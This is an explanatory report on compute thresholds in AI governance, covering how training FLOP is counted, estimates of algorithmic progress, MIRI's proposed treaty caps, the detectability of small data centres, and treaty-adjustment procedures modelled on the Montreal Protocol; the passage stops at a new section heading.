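# Adjustable compute limits and stepped responses to breaches in AI governance

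## What compute limits are and why they have to change

A compute limit is a rule that attaches a legal consequence to the amount of computation that goes into an AI model. Governments began to adopt such rules in 2023. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a limit of 10^25. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would apply such limits worldwide.

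Compute limits have two practical problems. A limit suits, at best, the year it was set, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. And a government that suspects someone of exceeding the limit has to act on evidence that could reflect either cheating or an arithmetic mistake.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed.

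For language models a short formula gives the total. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

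training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is above the European limit and below the former American one.

The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) counted the compute for the same model in detail and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Developers still treat the formula as standard, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and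 the formula counts only those.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training, and the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice, usually 20 to 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak, such a cluster would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for large training runs. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

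### The case for compute and the objections to it

A developer who has chosen a model size and dataset can calculate the total training compute before training starts. A limit on a model's capabilities would address people's worries more directly, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know those capabilities until after training, when it may be too late. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

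Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the early case for compute limits in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Besides being calculable in advance, compute is expensive, so a limit doesn't affect small developers. They estimated that renting the chips in 2024 would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. Compute also leaves physical traces, because thousands of specialised chips in one place need a building and a power supply. The cloud company that rents out the chips can estimate how much work they did without seeing the model or the data. So far this advantage is mostly potential because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects, the rules in force rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

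The last argument is that compute roughly tracks capability. "Scaling laws" link more training compute to fewer errors in predicting the next token, though they are regularities in past data and may not hold in the future. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used about one fiftieth of the compute of the largest. It scored 69.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the largest scored 87.3.

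Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed limits would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler dispute her conclusion but accept much of her premise. Compute correlates loosely with prediction error, prediction error loosely with capability, and capability loosely with risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which compute measures. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on more legal grounds that the AI Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems and that "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" depart from it.

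Another objection is that models can improve after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, which teaches a finished base model to follow instructions or to reason, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Some newer systems also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question (inference), and training totals don't include that compute.

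There is also no agreement on which compute to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. DeepSeek then spent roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, now recommend counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although a recital of the AI Act says to include synthetic data generation. Combined models are even harder to count. If a developer merges ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues choose the lower figure for simplicity and acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way.

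The European Commission answers some of these questions in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Developers may estimate compute from hardware or from the model's architecture, if the estimate is within a 30 per cent margin of error, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, anyone who modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European limit itself. The rule looks easy to apply but rather blunt, given that 2 per cent made a large difference in the mathematics example.

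Supporters respond that compute should serve only as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter". It picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine what safeguards they need. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires special risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, even though user numbers don't measure harm. This approach works well for models that exceed the limit but turn out to be harmless, because their developers only have to do some extra testing and paperwork. It works less well when clever post-training makes a small model dangerous, since the filter never catches that model. The AI Act partly covers this case by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below the limit.

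### Triggers and caps

The filter argument also works only if crossing the line has mild consequences. That is true of a trigger, a compute limit above which duties begin but the activity stays lawful. The European limit is a trigger. A developer whose general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test the model and secure it, but may still sell it. A cap is a compute limit above which the activity is prohibited. In its example treaty, MIRI proposes a cap at 10^24 FLOP and a trigger at 10^22 FLOP, above which developers must declare a run, obtain approval and accept monitoring. A new training run the size of Meta's would be legal in Europe, with obligations, but prohibited under MIRI's treaty because it would use 38 times as much compute as the cap allows.

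*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, draws the same distinction under the names "regulated" and "strict". Only four of the eight give numbers; the other four focus on how to verify an agreement.

A cap needs a different defence, because no later step corrects a wrong guess. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure should carry light and reversible consequences, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI would set its prohibition far below the compute used for the largest existing models, even though it does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would take. MIRI calls its choice a gamble, and would also restrict research into better training methods to keep the capability achievable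 with a given amount of compute from rising much. The disagreement is largely about how bad the worst outcome would be, since someone who expects an irreversible catastrophe will accept many needless prohibitions to avoid it.

### How each kind of limit goes out of date

A fixed compute limit covers more and more ordinary models over time. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so an amount that only a few leading laboratories once used comes within reach of many firms. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A range that wide is hard to plan for, and a regulator with staff for twenty thorough assessments could not handle the upper end.

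A fixed compute cap fails because it permits increasingly capable models as better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls by about a factor of three each year, but thinks the actual decline is faster.

The obvious way to update caps is to lower them, but whether a trigger should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the regulator wants to see the most advanced models of the day, the trigger should rise with the frontier. If it wants to see every model with a certain dangerous ability, the trigger should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, which will bring many more developers under the rule. Heim and Koessler add that a trigger may rise when models above it prove harmless, or when society has learned to cope with them.

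*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most people who propose treaties accept that compute limits will need revision. One draft treaty would have states meet at least once a year to review its limit, and Heim and Koessler thought revisions might be needed as often as every couple of months. Ordinary treaty-making is far too slow for such frequent changes.

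### Parties, changes and breaches

A party to a treaty is a state that has agreed to be bound by it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, which means giving final consent after any approval its own law requires. Suppose fifty states are parties to a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and want to lower it to 10^23. They could amend the treaty, but unless it says otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. If thirty ratified, they would have the lower cap and the other twenty would keep the old one. If the original treaty allows it, the parties could instead use an adjustment, a simpler procedure for changing a treaty's numbers without a new ratification.

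A breach is a failure to do what the treaty requires, and a sanction is a penalty for a breach, such as a restriction on trade or the loss of rights under the treaty. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so a company that trains too large a model breaks the national law that implements it and may be fined. The state is in breach if the treaty requires it to prevent such training and it fails to do so.

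Breaches can result from inability, error or deliberate evasion. A state may have no inspectors who understand data centres, or no legal power to enter them. A company cannot measure computation on machines it does not control, for example when another firm's closed model is used in the training. A developer may also cross a limit of 10^25 FLOP in good faith, because the average gap between the two methods of calculation is large enough that a run calculated at 0.8 × 10^25 by one may come to 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. Deliberate evasion means hiding a training run, or splitting it among sites so that no single report reaches the limit.

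The right response to a breach depends on its cause. A state that cannot comply needs money, training and time, and a sanction would not make it more able to comply. An honest mistake requires a corrected report and perhaps a clearer counting rule. If a regulator fines people for admitting mistakes, they will soon report fewer of them. Help does not stop evasion, because the party already knows how to comply and has decided not to.

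All three can look alike from outside. Erben and colleagues observe that when a developer's hardware records and its architecture imply different totals, the gap may come from undercounting or from a flaw in the method. The size of the gap helps distinguish the two. In earlier work they cite, the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two, so a tenfold gap is hard to explain as an arithmetic error. The pattern over time also helps. Honest errors should fall on both sides of a limit, so errors that always put a developer just below it are more suspicious.

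## Choosing the first number: how fast it ages and how low it can be checked

A cap loses its effect as training methods improve, so its drafters need to know how fast that happens. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g every year. To keep out the same models after t years, a cap of C has to fall to

C / g^t

Published central estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. These estimates give very different schedules when applied to the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's example treaty.

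| Yearly factor g | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because MIRI's treaty leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. If g is 16, in under two years a developer could, without declaring anything, train the models the treaty is meant to prohibit. MIRI expects the treaty to take one to two years to come into effect, and its limits would already be ageing during that time. At g = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods.

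### How researchers estimate g

The figure of 3 goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves with time. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval is 5 to 14 months, so after two years, matching the performance that a 10^24 FLOP cap originally allowed could take anywhere from 3.6 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The rate is similar for image recognition, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25.

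The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare an old model with a new one. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

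The weak point is k, which is based on only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply a g of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50.

Both 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a MIRI researcher's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten tests, the researcher took the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The slope of the line gives g for that score. The median g was 16, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60.

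Individual slopes ranged from about 2 to 30,000, partly because a single inefficient model can make a line start much too high. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, according to the available estimates. A week is too short for better training methods to explain that difference. The slope stayed steep without Grok 3, however, and a comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a fast pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which implies a factor of roughly 40 a year. The researcher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

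*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviews these estimates. Its author, who contributed to some of the studies, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, counting post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. After two years, that interval would put MIRI's cap between 2.5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP. A drafter can't write a reliable schedule for several years from a range this wide. The evidence supports little more than a fall of several times a year, and therefore frequent reviews.

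### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, the main run on general text. Later studies also capture some of the gains from post-training. Early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI. The choice of test also matters, because developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without improving it equally at other work, which would make progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute has only moved to that stage.

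A larger difference is that the MIRI researcher's analysis measures how soon others can match a known result with less compute, while Ho and colleagues wanted to know what better methods contribute at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of its training compute. The MIRI researcher's analysis deliberately includes distilled models, and Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate.

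The right rate for a limit therefore depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the capability in question. If a trigger should cover every model that can help with, say, a cyberattack, and a large model can already do this, the catch-up rate applies and the trigger will age very quickly. If a cap should prevent a capability that nobody has reached, developers have no stronger model to copy from, so the slower frontier rate is the better guide. MIRI's cap mostly serves this second purpose. But MIRI would also let people keep using existing models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so small runs could approach today's frontier at the catch-up rate.

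*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability varies between developers by a factor of up to 61. At g = 6, that is more than two years of average progress. A cap based on the average developer would therefore already be too high for the most efficient one.

The same study finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, although improvements shared by all developers account for a factor of only 7.5. The biggest reductions therefore occurred well below the frontier, where a strict cap would apply.

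*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points the other way. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If new methods help mainly in larger runs, then some of the measured progress comes from the growth of compute itself, and a cap that stops this growth would also slow the progress that makes the cap outdated. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and left out gains from post-training, so a drafter shouldn't count on this effect yet.

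### Restricting research to slow the ageing

A ban on research into better training methods would aim to lower g. If it cut g from 6 to 1.5, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall only to 4.4 × 10^23 after two years, instead of 2.8 × 10^22. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The cap alone wouldn't achieve this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or under a limit equal to the compute OpenAI used for its 2019 model GPT-2, so inspectors who watch only large clusters would miss that work.

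Enforcement would have to focus on people, for example through regular interviews with researchers. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, which makes it harder to staff a secret state programme without anyone noticing. Researchers could still move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may refuse to open their classified research to inspectors, just as they may refuse to open their military data centres. If AI systems learn to do the research, a ban that targets human researchers will achieve much less. MIRI would restrict monitored runs to a list of methods that existed before the treaty, so that a secret discovery couldn't be used openly at scale. The discoverer could still use it in runs too small to be monitored.

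### Triggers that have to rise

A trigger meant to catch only the largest models has to rise over time instead. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, a trigger of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^26 after two to stay at the same fraction of frontier compute.

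Suppose a regulator sets one trigger at 10^25 FLOP both to single out the largest models and to catch every model with a certain ability. After two years at g = 6, the trigger would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the first purpose and fall to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the second. These differ by a factor of 900, so the regulator must either use two triggers or decide which purpose matters more.

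A fixed compute limit would cover more developers each year, because the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It is also hard to predict how many models a low limit will cover. Epoch AI has projected this number from investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year and the share of them near the frontier. It warns that for a limit as low as 10^23 FLOP, the real number could easily be four times its projection, because its data include only notable models with enough public information.

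### Absolute, indexed and tested limits

MIRI's cap and the European trigger are absolute numbers. Developers can easily plan around them, but somebody has to revise them through whatever procedure the treaty or law provides.

An indexed limit would do some of this automatically. A trigger could apply to any run above one tenth of the largest known run, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP with Grok 4 as the reference. Frontier compute (with an interval of 4 to 6) is also easier to estimate than efficiency (with an interval of 2 to 50 for g). But the index depends on what developers disclose, and a secret run would leave it too low. A competitor's larger run could also raise the trigger above a developer's run while that run was under way, so the law would have to fix the reference on a set date, perhaps once a year. And a model that had to be tested last year might be exempt this year, though it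 is no safer.

Indexing a cap to the frontier makes little sense, because the frontier stops moving if everyone obeys the cap, and if someone breaks it, they gain a higher cap. The cap would have to follow efficiency instead. Researchers sometimes multiply a run's compute by the gain from better methods and call the result "effective compute", and a treaty could hold that product constant. This is the ageing formula in another form, and the parties would have to agree every year on g, which specialists estimate at anywhere from 2 to 50.

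Capability tests can correct some of these errors. If the number is a trigger, the models it picks out can then be tested. Under a cap, tests come too late to stop a dangerous run, but they can still help to decide when the number needs to change. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP matches one that took 10^24 the year before, the cap now allows models that previously needed twice as much compute. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their capability scale usually took two to three months to reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations without any acceleration. With that error rate, test results could start a review of the number but shouldn't change it automatically.

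### Why MIRI chose 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI can't use scaling laws to determine how much compute a superintelligent system would take. Someone would still have to connect the predicted error rates to real-world abilities, and the laws assume constant methods and data, which is far from the current situation. MIRI adds that today's models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and that models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be stronger by the time a treaty takes effect. It sees both the uncertainty and these risks as reasons to set a low number.

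A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the compute used to train two fairly recent models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the cap costs around a million dollars. MIRI expects the dangerous level of capability to be somewhere above today's best models but can't tell how far above, so it wants to keep new models below today's best as a precaution, not to freeze capabilities for its own sake.

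The trigger of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis, which is that it's high enough that hobbyists and people with ordinary computing jobs won't cross it by accident. It involves a second gamble, that any secret improvements in methods won't make superintelligence possible with less than 10^22 FLOP.

These reasons support a low cap, but they don't single out 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, the four that give numbers set caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At g = 6, progress covers that thousandfold gap in under four years. MIRI says it isn't tied to its numbers and negotiators should examine them closely. It also acknowledges that higher limits would be easier to monitor, because a run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, and that it gave this advantage little weight.

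### How small a data centre inspectors can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) gives it much more weight. The paper divides enforcement of a hardware-based treaty into three problems. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored chips do no prohibited work, that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and that no existing chips remain hidden.

A falling limit makes the first two problems more expensive to solve, but not hopeless. Inspectors monitor each chip separately, and as a last resort an operator can cut the power to the whole site. New chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

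Hidden chips get much harder to find as the limit falls, because a smaller run fits in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same combined computing speed.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to hide, though hiding one may be possible. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment. Its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws 1 MW and can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

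Electricity records also become less useful as the load shrinks. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, although cryptocurrency mines and factories have similar loads. A load of 100 kW doesn't stand out among millions of commercial customers. The utility also has to cooperate, and an operator with its own generator won't appear in the utility's records.

The 10 MW figure comes from an open-source study in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a general boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the number rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also did little work on deliberate concealment,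 which would push the boundary up. They cannot rule out that a state actively hiding its sites could conceal one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records provide a partial check. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of those.

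### From chips to days

The size of a site and the speed of its chips determine how long it needs for a run. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
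| 10,000 | 10 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 183 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

The bottom row shows the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored. Its 16 chips reach the trigger of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and the cap of 10^24 in five years. MIRI gives 730 days for the cap, but that assumes the chips run at full speed the whole time, which they don't in practice. The scheme therefore has more margin here than MIRI claims, although MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

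The more serious gap is between 16 chips and 10,000. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital's cooling plant from above and can exceed MIRI's cap in a month. A site just under the 10 MW point can perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so satellite images alone can't confirm that a state respects any cap below that. Most verification research also deals with larger projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on thousands of chips used for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times MIRI's cap.

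As methods improve, dangerous runs shrink to fit sites too small for satellites to find. A capability that needs 10,000 chips for 100 days today will need only 1,000 once efficiency has improved tenfold. That takes about two years at g = 3, fifteen months at g = 6 and ten months at g = 16. Better chips add to the problem because they fit the same computation into a smaller building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or cover a great deal from the start.

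### Margins for error, post-training and distributed training

The drafter also needs to leave some distance between the legal number and the level that is actually dangerous, first because compute measurements are imprecise. If an estimate of a run's compute can be off by a factor of two, an inspector enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to stop runs at a measured 5 × 10^23 to be sure that none exceeds it, but has to wait for a measured 2 × 10^24 to be sure that a run has exceeded it. A treaty could use both numbers, with inspectors asking questions at the lower one and making accusations only at the higher.

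Post-training calls for a larger margin because it can add so much ability. MIRI sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which also applies to models from before the treaty. For DeepSeek-R1, that allows about 2.5 per cent of the original compute. The cap limits how far developers can improve an existing model, but it probably doesn't prevent large gains in a single skill, since the small model in the earlier mathematics example needed only about 2 per cent of its original compute.

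Distributed training splits a run among several sites, none of which has to be large. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain about as many chips as one site of 1,000, and together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked as efficiently as the single site. Slow connections between sites would currently reduce their speed, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make it harder for them to hold a large model. If that failed, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Lowering the size would make monitoring more intrusive, and a competent operator might disguise the traffic.

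Together, the margins lower the cap considerably. Suppose drafters believed that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be dangerous, and allowed a factor of 2 for measurement, 10 for post-training and 6 for a year of progress before the next review. The cap would be 10^26 / 120, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 24 days. Satellites can't verify a cap that low, even though the starting point was far above MIRI's cap. The calculated cap could be somewhat higher if the estimate of g already includes post-training, because some of the gains would then be counted twice.

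Drafters could raise the cap to a level that inspectors can check from outside, but they would give up most of the margin. Or they could keep the cap low and rely on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the treaty tracks all new chips, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty starts. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. The search will become harder as chips spread, so a low cap would be easier to check if it were agreed soon rather than several years from now.

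## Choosing a procedure for changing the number: what treaties have done

A cap that has to fall severalfold a year needs a procedure that works within months. Ordinary treaty amendments are too slow because countries have to ratify them separately. Governments have found several ways to change a number or a list without ratifying every change, in treaties on ozone-depleting gases, shipping, whaling, chemical weapons and battleships.

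### Adjustment by majority vote

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original 1987 text capped each developed country's consumption at its 1986 level, then lowered the cap to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries could delay each step by ten years.

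Article 2(9) of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which includes all changes up to 2018, lets the parties change these percentages by a vote. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs. A proposal based on their work has to reach all parties six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new number takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and it binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

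Suppose 100 parties vote, 60 of them developing countries and 40 richer ones. A change needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from developing countries and 21 from richer ones. If all 40 richer countries and 27 developing ones voted in favor, the proposal would have 67 votes but would still fail because too few developing countries supported it.

The parties used this procedure twice in the first five years. The table shows how much CFC a developed country could consume, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

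| Year | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

So a planned halving by 1998 became a complete phase-out by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. The London decision also committed the parties to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

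In the first row, the London text replaced the 80 per cent step and left the 1986 level in force until the end of 1994, so for a short time it was looser than the original. Copenhagen closed most of that gap before it took effect. The same vote can evidently raise or lower a number, so a drafter who wants only reductions would have to rule out increases.

Adjustments can be very small. In 1995 the parties replaced "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in one of the figures for HCFCs, a group of gases less harmful to the ozone layer, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. They can also use the procedure to revise the weights that convert tonnes of different gases into a common measure of harm. A compute treaty needs a similar procedure for its counting rules, because whether synthetic data or post-training counts toward the total can matter as much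 as the limit. If only the limit were adjustable, changing those rules would require ratification.

In practice, changes take more than six months to come into force, because the six-month delay starts only when the UN sends its notification. The London changes took a little over eight months. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties adopted changes on 7 December 1995 that took effect on 5 August 1996, again about eight months. The Copenhagen changes, which the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties, took ten months. Including the six months' advance notice of the proposal, the whole process takes 14 to 16 months. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year (g = 6), the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 8 to 11 in that time.

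The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that industry could replace CFCs with other gases, and chemical firms could earn money from the replacements. A company barred from training a larger model has no equivalent product to sell, so firms under a falling compute cap would have more reason to resist each reduction.

### Where adjustment ends: the Kigali Amendment

The parties can adjust limits only for substances that the protocol already covers. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older gases, don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. To limit them, the parties had to adopt an amendment, which they did in Kigali in October 2016. It came into force in January 2019, after twenty parties had ratified it, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it. China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. By late 2026, about 175 of the 198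 parties had ratified.

Once a state has ratified, however, the parties can change its HFC limits by the fast procedure, as they can the protocol's other limits. The slow procedure was needed only to bring a new group of gases under the protocol. A compute treaty that covers only training would likewise need a second round of ratification if governments later wanted to limit the compute that models use to answer questions. Drafters could avoid this by including that compute from the start, even with a limit so high that it affects nobody at first.

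### Counting silence as consent

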